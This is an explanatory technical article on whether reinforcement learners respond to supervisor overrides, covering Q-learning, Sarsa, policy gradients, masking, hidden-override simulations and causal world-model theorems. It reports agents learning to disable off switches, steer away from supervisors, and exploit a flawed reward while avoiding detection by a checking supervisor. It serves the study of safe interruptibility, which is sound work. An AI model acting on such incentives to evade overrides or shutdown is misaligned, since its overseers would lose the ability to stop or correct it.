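Here E is the average over next states s′, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as in a world without overrides. In the example, the robot updates the value of "go" only when "go" takes effect, and a forced stop updates "stop" instead. The robot therefore learns a value of 10 for both "go" and heading for the main crossing. It goes there, proposes "go" every time and earns 5. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution if every action takes effect in every state infinitely often.

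**Policy value** is the objective behind Sarsa, an algorithm that replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

When overrides occur, a′ can be either the action drawn from the policy or the action that takes effect. Virtual Sarsa uses the action drawn from the policy, so P_A again drops out of the equation and the algorithm ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had proposed this change under the name Safe Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes effect. In the example, the next action after heading for the main crossing is "go" half of the time and "stop" half of the time, so the trip is worth 5 and the robot prefers the side crossing. Yet if the robot were at the main crossing, it would compare 10 for "go" with 8 for "creep" and propose "go". Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides of later actions,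 but not for a possible override of the action the robot is about to propose.

| Learning rule | Choice at the depot | Proposal at the main crossing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | main | go | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | side | go | 7 |
| Reward maximisation | main | creep | 8 |

Empirical Sarsa may also have no solution to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where the supervisor steps in only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty, and then substitutes a low-reward action. As long as the policy sometimes picks another action, action 3 has the highest value. Once the policy always picks action 3, its value drops to −0.8, below action 1's value of 2. No policy is optimal under the action values it produces, so no solution exists.

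Whether a learning algorithm responds to overrides depends on whether the override rule enters the equation that the algorithm solves. Leike and colleagues, who built the gridworlds later used to compare these algorithms, saw Sarsa respond to overrides while Q-learning ignored them, and first suspected that this was because Sarsa is on-policy. But Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it learns about its current policy, as on-policy algorithms do. Evolution strategies are also on-policy, and they behave differently from both versions of Sarsa.

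The result can also depend on which action the log records. If the log in the example held proposed actions instead of executed ones, half of the entries for "go" would show a reward of 0. Q-learning would then value "go" at 5 and choose "creep", just like the reward maximiser. The theorem that Q-learning ignores overrides applies to a learner that records executed actions.

### Steering the world and shaping the policy

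An agent can respond to overrides in two ways, which Langlois and Everitt distinguish using influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for decisions and rewards. Here the decision is the policy, and one node represents the override rule P_A. An arrow runs from P_A to the policy because training under a different rule may produce a different policy. Another runs from P_A to each executed action because the rule helps determine that action.

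A learning algorithm has a reason to respond to P_A only if P_A can affect the same reward along two paths, one that passes through the policy and one that does not. The point where the paths meet shows what the agent gains by responding.

The policy can affect how the override rule changes the current action, before the policy has influenced any later state. The agent then gains by shaping its policy so that the rule interferes less with what it is doing now. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial policy incentive. The resulting behavior can be harmless, as with creeping across, or harmful, as when a network looks interpretable to an inspector but isn't.

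The policy can also affect later overrides, because it influences the current action, which influences the next state, where the override rule applies. This creates an adversarial state incentive, in which the agent gains by steering towards states with fewer overrides, whether by taking the side crossing, hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch.

Reward maximisation has both incentives. The diagram for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa has no arrow from P_A to the actions because their equations treat each proposed action as if it took effect, so these rules have neither incentive. The diagram for empirical Sarsa lacks the arrow to the current action but keeps the arrows to later ones, so this rule has only the state incentive.

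A designer may want an agent to respond to overrides. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats avoiding overrides as an extra reward term added to an existing policy. If the supervisor steps in when the policy does something an expert would not, an agent that avoids overrides moves closer to the expert. The analysis covers supervisors whose behaviour tracks the difference between agent and expert, and it does not show the same result for a supervisor the agent can evade.

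### What the agents did in tests

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions on a task called Simulation-Oversight. An agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, but 10% of the time it randomly ends up in the other one. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, which gives a reward of −3.

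Each algorithm was trained 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 of its runs ended in the same policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor repeatedly caught them. Allowing for the slips, that policy earns an average reward of −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learned to expect the abort and chose the simulation, where exploiting the flaw earned it 0.6 on average. Choosing reality and doing the task without exploiting the flaw would have earned 1.8. The direct reward maximiser, an evolution strategy, adapted to being checked and earned the most.

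Because of how the algorithms broke ties, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started training with the honest policy and a reward close to 2, then learned a policy that earned less reward. Langlois and Everitt take this as evidence against the common assumption that reinforcement learning always leads to reward-maximising behaviour. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, because an agent that keeps getting caught shows its overseer that the reward is flawed.

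They also used modified versions of two gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first detours to a button that disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward, but a random action then replaces the agent's own 90% of the time, and in this version the random moves tend to lead away from the goal. The main text reports 15 runs of 100 million steps, but the appendix mentions 10 runs of 10 million.

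| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both environments. Q-learning accepted the switch and drank the whisky because its equation does not include P_A. It valued each later move as if the move would take effect, so it assigned no penalty to being drunk. Such an algorithm will also not protect its own motors if the damage shows up as actions that fail to happen.

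The designer can solve this problem by logging the two kinds of event differently, if they can tell them apart. Logging the proposed action for random drunken moves makes those moves part of how the world works, so Q-learning learns to avoid them, while logging the executed action for the supervisor's stops means Q-learning keeps ignoring them. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the modification depends only on the state and what the policy does there. A supervisor who rehearses the policy elsewhere doesn't meet this condition. Someone must also decide in advance, for every possible cause, whether the agent should take it into account.

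### Where policy gradients fall

Many current systems, including the drones of Conrad and colleagues, learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than Q-learning or Sarsa. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Orseau and Armstrong thought it unclear whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest one, REINFORCE, on a slot machine with three arms that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the override rule favours whichever arms the policy avoids. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to always propose the best arm. REINFORCE came to split its proposals about evenly between the best and second-best arms, and it received the least reward of the five algorithms tested. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

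Much of the answer follows from the update equation. For each step of an episode, a policy-gradient method changes the policy in the direction

∇ log π(xₜ | sₜ) · (Gₜ − b)

The first factor is the change that makes action xₜ more likely. Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and b is a baseline, usually the return that the learner already expected in that state. PPO multiplies the whole product by a ratio, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The ratio starts at 1, so PPO's first step is in the same direction as the original update. The effect of an override then depends on which action is used as xₜ.

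Suppose the learning rule credits the proposed action, and the supervisor reacts only to the state and the proposal. The probability of an episode is then the product of the policy's probabilities for its proposals, the supervisor's probabilities for what to execute, and the world's probabilities for what follows. Training changes only the policy's probabilities, so the average update is the exact gradient of the average return with the supervisor present. This is reward maximisation, and it creates both incentives. At the main crossing, a proposal to creep earns a credit of 8 − b and a proposal to go earns 5 − b on average, so training favours creeping whatever the value of b.

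PPO and REINFORCE with this form of credit are still weaker than a true reward maximiser when the supervisor examines the whole policy. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor's factor depends on what the policy does in the simulation, but the update omits that dependence. It trains the simulated behaviour only on simulated rewards, which are higher for exploiting the flaw than for completing the task. Once the agent reliably exploits the flaw in simulation, every visit to reality ends in an abort, so the agent learns to choose the simulation. It should end up behaving as empirical Sarsa did.

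**Credit to the executed action.** Under this rule, a forced stop changes the probability of proposing "stop". The executed actions no longer come from the policy, so the baseline does not cancel out, and the result depends on details that should not matter. For example, suppose a robot can either go for a reward of 10 or stop for a reward of 0, half of its "go" proposals are overridden, and there is no baseline. The robot learns to go. If 20 is added to both rewards, going is still the better action, but the robot learns to stop because every forced stop is now credited with 20.

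Using the average reward as the baseline removes that absurdity, but the outcome still depends on what the robot happens to propose already. At the main crossing, once the robot rarely proposes to stop, the average update leads to "creep" if the robot already proposes creeping more than five ninths of the time, and to "go" otherwise. The method therefore has no single objective to compare with the other three.

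In principle, the ratio could correct this. If its denominator were the probability that the action took effect under the policy and supervisor together, and the learner multiplied the ratios along the whole episode, the update would be the gradient for a world without overrides. As in Q-learning, the overrides would then not affect what the agent learns to do. But the learner would need to know how likely the supervisor was to step in each time, and the products have very high variance over long episodes.

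Robot learners often include a critic, a network that estimates action values. *SmoothRL* (2026) gives the critic the executed action, even when it is a human command. How such a learner responds to future overrides should depend on which next action its critic uses, as it did for Sarsa.

**Masking.** The third option, used in the drone study, is to skip the policy update on overridden steps, which looks neutral. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives the mask for a supervisor whose decision to step in depends only on the state. In states where the supervisor acts, the executed action does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is zero. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (2024) similarly finds that the ratio is always 1 in those states.

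In this case, however, the masked update is still the exact gradient of the average return with the supervisor present. Masking removes the factor ∇ log π at the overridden step. It does not remove the rewards that follow the override from the returns of earlier steps. If the supervisor takes over at step k, then for every earlier step t

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻ᵗRₖ + …

and Rₖ and everything after it depend on what the supervisor did. Suppose the supervisor holds the robot at the main crossing no matter what it proposes. The mask covers every step there, and the policy for that spot never changes. But the choice at the depot is unmasked. Heading for the main crossing returns 0, heading for the side crossing returns 7, and the robot learns to take the side crossing. The state incentive has survived the mask.

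If the supervisor responds to the proposal, masking also distorts what the robot learns at that step. It removes half of the "go" proposals from the data, and the other half have a reward of 10. With a baseline of b, the average credit per proposal is therefore 5 − b/2 for "go" and 8 − b for "creep", so the robot shifts toward "creep" only while b is below 6. If the baseline equals the average reward at that crossing, the robot settles on proposing "go" two thirds of the time. If the baseline is learned only from steps without an override, it lies between 8 and 10, and the robot learns to propose "go" every time. In both cases the average reward at the main crossing is below 7, so the robot again learns to prefer the side crossing.

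These results describe average updates for a policy with separate probabilities for each state. A neural network shares parameters between states, so learning in other states can also change its behaviour at a masked step, and the mask leaves that change uncorrected. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* warns that the policy can stay unreliable in the states that often trigger interventions.

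To protect earlier steps, a method has to change the returns as well. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), on training robots with human takeovers, describes two problems that arise otherwise. When a human rescues an episode and it succeeds, the steps that led to the near-failure get credit for the success. When the episode fails despite the human's help, the failure counts against the human's corrections. The method therefore assigns the outcome only to the steps that the policy executes after the intervention. Because earlier steps get no signal from the outcome, the robot cannot learn from it to avoid the main crossing or to count on a rescue there.

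### Hiding the override

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes keeping the override out of the agent's experience. When a human presses the button, the robot's software switches the agent's sensors and motor commands to a simulated copy of the world. The agent continues its task there and keeps receiving reward while the human controls the real robot. If the simulation produces the same data as the real world would, the agent never experiences a loss that it could connect with the button.

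They considered and rejected two simpler remedies. Hiding the button from the sensors doesn't help, because an agent that doesn't know the button exists can still learn that locking a door leads to longer trials and more reward. Rewarding the agent for interruptions requires exactly the right amount in the right states. If the reward is too small, the agent is still better off disabling the button, and if it is too large, the agent may have a reason to seek interruptions.

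Returning control to the agent is difficult because the real robot may be far from its task, and the agent would lose reward while moving it back. Riedl and Harrison therefore have a non-learning copy of the agent steer the real robot back while the original keeps learning in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward seen so far, the original replaces the copy and takes control of the robot.

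One experiment used Q-learning in a small gridworld and ran for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a goal cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walked around the grid and regularly pressed a button, after which the agent was moved away from the goal.

| Condition | Total reward per trial | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9,967 | No |
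| Presses begin after training | 5,655 | No |
| Presses during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Presses during training, with simulation | 9,967 | No |
| Same, but without the gradual handback | 9,758 | No |

The 9,967 points with the simulation include reward for work done only in simulation. The real robot spent 263 steps of the trial away from the goal. The last condition was also fragile. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and stopped charging for steps outside the goal, the agent disabled the button every time without the gradual handback, but did not with the full procedure.

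In the third condition, Q-learning learned to disable the button, which seems to contradict the theorem that it ignores overrides. This is probably because of how the remote control was logged. If it is recorded as an unexplained change of position instead of a series of the agent's own moves, Q-learning treats it as part of the environment's transitions and learns to avoid it if doing so increases its expected reward.

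Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the method always works, and their test world had only one source of reward. They also assume that the agent cannot inspect or change the circuits that redirect its data. If the simulation were noticeably harder or easier than reality, the agent would again lose or gain reward when the button is pressed. Even when the method works, the agent never experiences the override, so it cannot learn from the override that the road was dangerous.

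### Several learners

When several agents learn in the same world, one can learn to prevent overrides of another, even if each ignores its own overrides. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is very close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never overrides his own car. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. When it snows, Adam needs to brake but is afraid to.

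Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by comparing the agent with an optimal policy. When several agents are learning, that policy is not well defined, because each agent's best action depends on what the others are learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the definition with two conditions. First, overrides must not prevent the agents from trying every action in every state infinitely often. Second, given the current values, the state and the action, the next update to those values must not depend on θ, the probability of an override.

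Whether Q-learning satisfies the second condition depends on what each agent sees. If every agent observes the actions of all the others, it learns a value for each combination of actions. Overrides change how often a combination occurs but not what follows from it, so the condition holds. An agent that sees only its own action lacks this protection. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove it with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose that the second agent currently prefers 1, explores at random with probability ε, and that its supervisor forces it to play 1 with probability θ. When the first agent plays 0, it gets the reward with probability

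(ε/2) · (1 − θ).

With ε = 0.2, that is 10% without overrides and 5% when θ = 0.5. Overriding the second agent therefore halves what the first agent learns to expect from playing 0.

The remedy is to signal to every agent, at each step, whether any agent was overridden, so that all of them can discard the steps with overrides before learning. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias, for instance by making a state seem unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this danger but prove that, in their model, each action in each state has the same outcomes in the remaining steps as it would without overrides. The proof covers only what an agent learns from a single step. Overrides can still make some situations more common than others, and so lead the agents to settle into one stable arrangement where several are possible. El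 Mhamdi and colleagues also expect that a neural network may overfit to the states that overrides push it into.

### What the supervisor may know

All of these guarantees require that the supervisor know no more about the state than the agent does, though the supervisor may be clumsy, hostile or obsessive. Once the learner has taken the state and the executed action into account, an override then gives it no further information about what will happen next. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, interruptions depend on the agent's own history. Langlois and Everitt's rule P_A depends on the policy and on a state that the learner can see, and El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that everyone observes the state with certainty.

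The condition fails when the supervisor can see a lorry that the robot cannot. The learned value of "go" then becomes too high, as in the earlier crossing example. Q-learning's values now change with the supervisor's detection rate, even though P_A is still missing from its equation, because the supervisor determines which rewards the robot sees. A robot trained this way would accept its off switch but still overestimate the value of crossing.

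## Whether invariance or general competence produces a causal model of overrides

A causal model would correct the robot's overestimate of the crossing by including danger as a cause of the reward and the supervisor as a cause of whether "go" takes effect. Two lines of research suggest that a learner might acquire such a model without anyone building it in. One makes the learner keep only the relations that stay the same when circumstances change. The other proves that an agent able to cope with enough changes, or to pursue enough goals, must contain a model of its world. Both need extra assumptions to apply to overrides, and those assumptions often fail.

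### Relations that survive a change of supervisor

*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for the direct causes of a target variable using data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years. For each set of candidate variables, the method tests whether the target has the same distribution given those variables in every environment. It then returns the variables common to all the sets that pass.

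The method assumes that the environments may differ in any way except in how the target responds to its direct causes, and that no unrecorded variable influences both the target and the candidates. Under these assumptions, the set of true causes passes the test, apart from statistical error. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that everything the method returns is a direct cause. It may miss some causes, and it returns nothing if the environments are too similar.

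For the crossing robot, the environments can be months with different override rates, and the target is the reward. Suppose the robot always proposes "go" and the supervisor catches none of the dangers in the first month, half in the second and all in the third. The robot's average reward for "go" rises with the detection rate whether it is grouped by proposed or executed action, as calculated earlier, so neither average is stable. But given both the danger and the executed action, the reward is the same in every month.

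| Variables used to predict the reward | Supervisor stops dangerous crossings | Supervisor stops crossings at random |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Changes | Changes |
| Executed action | Changes | Stable |
| Danger | Changes | Changes |
| Danger and executed action | Stable | Stable |

With random overrides, the method returns only the executed action. Random stops don't change the mix of safe and dangerous roads, so the executed action passes the test alone and the method omits danger, even though danger also causes the reward.

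If the robot can't sense danger, it can't use the set in the last row. Every other set fails in the left-hand column, so the method finds no causes. The designer can at least infer from this that an assumption is false.

The robot doesn't have to see the danger itself, as long as it sees everything the supervisor's decision depends on. Suppose a microphone picks up engine noise at 90% of dangerous crossings and 10% of safe ones. If the supervisor relies only on that microphone, "go" is worth about −31.5 when there is engine noise and 8.4 when there isn't. These values stay the same whatever share of the noisy crossings the supervisor stops, unless it stops all of them. If the supervisor also watches the road, both values rise with the detection rate.

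Even when invariance works, the resulting model of the crossing leaves out the supervisor. Given the danger and the executed action, the reward doesn't depend on who chose the action, so a source flag adds nothing to the stable prediction. A learner could also model the supervisor by estimating each causal factor separately. Deng and colleagues describe a causal model as a collection of distributions, one for each possible intervention. In this example, only the factor that determines the executed action changes between months, while the frequency of danger and the rewards stay the same. A learner that estimated these factors separately could attribute the change to the supervisor rather than the road.

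### Invariance inside a network

A network that learns from camera images has no list of named variables whose subsets it could test. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues instead train a representation Φ of the input such that the same final predictor is best in every environment. Their practical version lets Φ output the prediction directly and multiplies it by a dummy number w, fixed at 1. Training then minimises

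Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ · (dLₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where Lₑ is the prediction error in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If rescaling the prediction would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below five or not, and a random quarter of the labels were wrong. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 17.1% in the test. One trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 66.9%, compared with the 75% that the best predictor that ignores colour would score.

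The method needs a stable relation that the network can extract from its input. A robot that cannot sense danger lacks one. Let g be its predicted reward for an executed "go" and s its prediction for "stop". With squared error and detection rate q, the slope is zero when

(1 − 0.2q)g² − (10q − 2)g + 0.2q·s² = 0.

Only g = s = 0 works for two different detection rates. With a large enough λ, the network therefore predicts 0 for both actions. These predictions are perfectly invariant, but they can't help the agent decide whether to cross.

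Later work found problems even where a stable relation exists. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) showed that the method can fail for linear models unless there are more environments than unstable features, and can fail badly for non-linear models when the test data differ enough from the training data. This is discouraging for overrides, because supervisors can differ in many ways and a log may contain only a few supervisors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) found that the practical version can miss the invariant predictor in simple variants of the coloured-digit task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, compared many such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well.

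### Invariance for agents that act

An agent that imitates logged actions can learn an unstable relation between past and current actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. In simulated tasks, including Atari games, adding the previous action to the input made the imitators perform worse.

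Overrides can lead to the same mistake. If a supervisor holds the robot at the kerb for several moments, the log records a run of "stop" entries, and the best predictor of each "stop" may be the one before it. A robot that imitates the log could then keep standing still because it has just stood still. Because more recordings alone would not have been enough, De Haan and colleagues trained one policy that could act under many candidate causal graphs, then used new interventions to pick a graph, either by running the policy in the environment or by asking the expert.

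Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) applied invariance to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. In a block MDP, the agent receives rich observations, such as images, and each observation belongs to exactly one underlying state. The environments share underlying dynamics and rewards but differ in what the agent observes. For linear problems, the method finds the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on. The resulting state description omits whatever has no influence on the return. For images, the method trains a network to predict rewards and next states from a representation, and penalises the representation if a classifier can identify the environment from it.

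The crossing fits this framework only if the camera shows the danger, since otherwise a safe state and a dangerous one can produce the same image. The log must also record executed actions. If it records proposals, the result of "go" depends on the supervisor, so the dynamics differ between months. Even when both conditions hold, the classifier penalty discourages any memory of overrides, because frequent overrides would help the classifier identify a month with an attentive supervisor.

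Recent work suggests that prediction alone doesn't produce the right causal structure. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes the internal variables of learned visual world models as often entangled and only weakly aligned with causal factors. The paper adds a module that forces these variables into a causal graph and reports better generalisation and more consistent counterfactual predictions.

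*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) has the agent keep track of what varies instead of discarding it. It treats each change of circumstances as an intervention on a causal model, and the agent maintains a joint belief about the current state and which circumstances it is in. For the robot, this would be a belief about both the danger and the supervisor. Suppose it thinks a perfect supervisor and no supervisor are equally likely. Ten safe crossings leave that belief unchanged, because a safe crossing has probability 0.8 with or without a supervisor. The robot learns whether it has a supervisor only at the first dangerous crossing, through either an override or an accident.

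### Why an adaptable agent must have a causal model

These methods try to put causal structure into a learner. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model, however its designers trained it.

The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. They also allow mixtures, which apply different interventions with given probabilities. The agent is told which change has occurred and must choose a policy without retraining. Its regret, δ, is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy. If δ is 0 for all such mixtures, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences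 the reward, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study. If δ is small, an observer can still recover an approximate model from the policies. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

One condition is that no single policy is best under every distribution, since otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything about its surroundings.

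The proof reads probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose there is no supervisor and that danger has probability 0.5 in fog and 0.125 in clear weather. An observer knows the rewards but not these probabilities. The observer tells the robot that a fraction c of crossings will be foggy and that the rest are guaranteed safe. The expected reward for "go" is then

c · (10 − 60 · 0.5) + (1 − c) · 10 = 10 − 30c.

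An optimal robot switches from "go" to "stop" at c = 1/3, from which the observer can infer the probability of 0.5. In clear weather "go" is worth 2.5, so the observer instead mixes clear crossings with guaranteed dangerous ones. The robot now switches when about 95% of crossings are clear, which implies a probability of 0.125. Because the observer set the weather from outside, the difference between the two probabilities means that fog must influence danger. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition for the general case. The agent must know how the direct causes affect the reward, then how their own causes affect them, and so on upstream. Richens and Everitt ran a version of this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments to measure how regret affects the accuracy of the recovered model.

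The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that if the training data cannot identify the causal model, the agent can't learn to generalise either. The crossing log with a detection rate of 0.5 is an example, because it is compatible with "go" being worth anything from −2 to 4 without the supervisor. A robot that goes with probability x has an expected regret of 2x if the true value is −2 and 4(1 − x) if it is 4. For any x, at least one of these is 4/3 or more, so no learning algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below 4/3 from that log.

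### Whether the theorem covers overrides

Slides that Richens and Everitt prepared for the paper describe a medical assistant trained on people who take painkillers when they feel ill. The assistant is then used by someone whose doctor has prescribed painkillers for recurring headaches. The doctor's decision changes what the assistant can infer about the user's health from painkiller use. The theorem covers this change because painkiller use is a variable in the environment, while the assistant's own decision is the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, the theorem can cover a robot that watches a supervisor override a different robot.

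The theorem doesn't apply to overrides of the agent's own action. It assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the reward through any other variable. If the decision is the robot's proposal, this assumption is false, because the proposal affects the reward through the executed action. If the decision is the executed action, an override changes the decision itself, and Richens and Everitt explicitly exclude such changes. They do expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, because they think the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

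Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove an extension of this kind in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, sets out an algorithm and its assumptions. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects and how they respond to it, and the algorithm recovers the rest. For a robot whose proposals may be overridden, the executed action is one of those variables, and the way it responds to the proposal is the override rule. The observer would therefore have to supply the override rule rather than recover it with the algorithm.

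An override can be split into a supervisor's command and a switch that executes the command if there is one and the robot's proposal if there isn't. Suppose the supervisor bases the command only on the road. The switch depends on the proposal, but its rule is trivial, so the observer can supply it. The supervisor's habits then affect only the command, which is a separate variable. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat other agents' decisions as ordinary variables, so their algorithm could in principle recover those habits from the policy of a robot that adapts optimally. This doesn't work if the supervisor reacts to the proposal, because the robot's decision then directly affects the command. The algorithm also requires the reward to depend directly on the agent's decision, which would be true if, for example, the robot were penalized whenever an override replaced its proposal.

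### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that faces a variety of goals instead of changes in the environment. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions based on that goal and what has happened so far. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment must be fully observed and have finitely many states, each reachable from every other.

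The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or can pursue longer goals. The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose a supervisor cancels half of the robot's "go" proposals at random, and the robot sees only whether it got across. An observer asks the robot either to raise its left arm and then get across on at most k of 100 tries, or to raise its right arm and then get across on more than k. A capable robot raises its right arm for small k and switches to its left at about k = 50, so the observer can infer that "go" works about half of the time. This goal has a depth of 201 because it has one sub-goal for the arm and two for each try. For a perfect agent, the error in the estimate is at most 0.05.

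The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the supervisor cancels one proposal in a thousand, the permitted error at the same depth is about 0.003, three times the probability of a cancellation, so the robot could satisfy the theorem with a policy that shows no sign that overrides exist.

The recovered model also contains no supervisor, only a "go" that fails half the time. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't determine the causal relation between two variables at the same moment. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

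Agents that care only about the immediate result are an exception. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic and prove that an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no useful bound on any transition probability. Their proof constructs a policy that is optimal for immediate goals whatever that probability is. Roughly, choosing the action most likely to succeed right now requires ranking the actions, but not knowing how likely each is to succeed. A myopic robot might therefore prefer "creep" to "go" without its policy showing how often the supervisor intervenes.

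One experiment tested agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formal bound guarantees nothing about them. Yet the average error of the transitions recovered from the agents was low, and it shrank as they learned to pursue longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observable environments and to agents that act partly at random. For stochastic agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning a model of its environment by randomising its choices, although an observer can recover a less accurate model from it than from a deterministic agent.

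### Agents that ignore overrides

Both theorems start from competence, measured by what actually happens. An agent whose learning rule ignores overrides lacks that competence wherever overrides matter.

In the main crossing from the previous section, "go" earns 10, "creep" earns 8 and the supervisor cancels half of the "go" proposals. If the supervisor is on duty for a fraction c of the time, proposing "go" is worth 10 − 5c. An agent that adapts to the supervisor's hours should switch to creeping at c = 0.4, and an observer who saw the switch could calculate the override rate. Q-learning proposes "go" at every value of c. With the supervisor always present, its regret is 3, since it earns 5 when it could earn 8. It therefore fails any regret bound below 3 for this set of changes, and an observer can't infer the override rate from its behaviour.

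The same agent fails the condition of the 2025 theorem. A planner that assumed every "go" would take effect would bet on more than k successes in its 100 tries, for every k below 100. At k = 99, it would win only if all 100 tries succeeded, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Its failure rate is practically 1, so the error bound is vacuous. An observer who applied the procedure anyway would conclude that "go" always works.

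That conclusion is correct for a world without overrides. If the agent is highly competent in such a world, the theorems imply that it has a good model of the road and of its own movements, but not that it has a model of the supervisor. The agent doesn't need a model of the supervisor for the objective that its learning rule optimizes.

Responding to overrides during training isn't enough for the theorems to apply either. A reward maximiser trained under this supervisor learns to creep, but creeping is the best choice at any override rate above one fifth, so we can infer little from its policy except that overrides affected what it learned. The theorems would apply only if the agent could respond correctly to many different supervisors, or to many goals whose success depends on overrides, without being retrained each time.

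### A model in the behaviour and a model in the network

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model, for example to plan. Suppose an enormous table stored the correct action for every combination of history and goal. The theorem would apply to this table, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities by querying it with enough goals. But no entry would represent the probability that "go" fails, and looking up an action would not involve calculating that probability.

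The theorems are therefore about what an observer could compute from the agent's choices, which may differ from what a probe finds in the network. As Richens and colleagues note, an agent may have learned a good model but plan badly with it. A probe could then find knowledge that the agent's behaviour does not reveal. Conversely, a robot might respond correctly to every change of supervisor through many separate habits, with no single component that a probe could read as "overridden".

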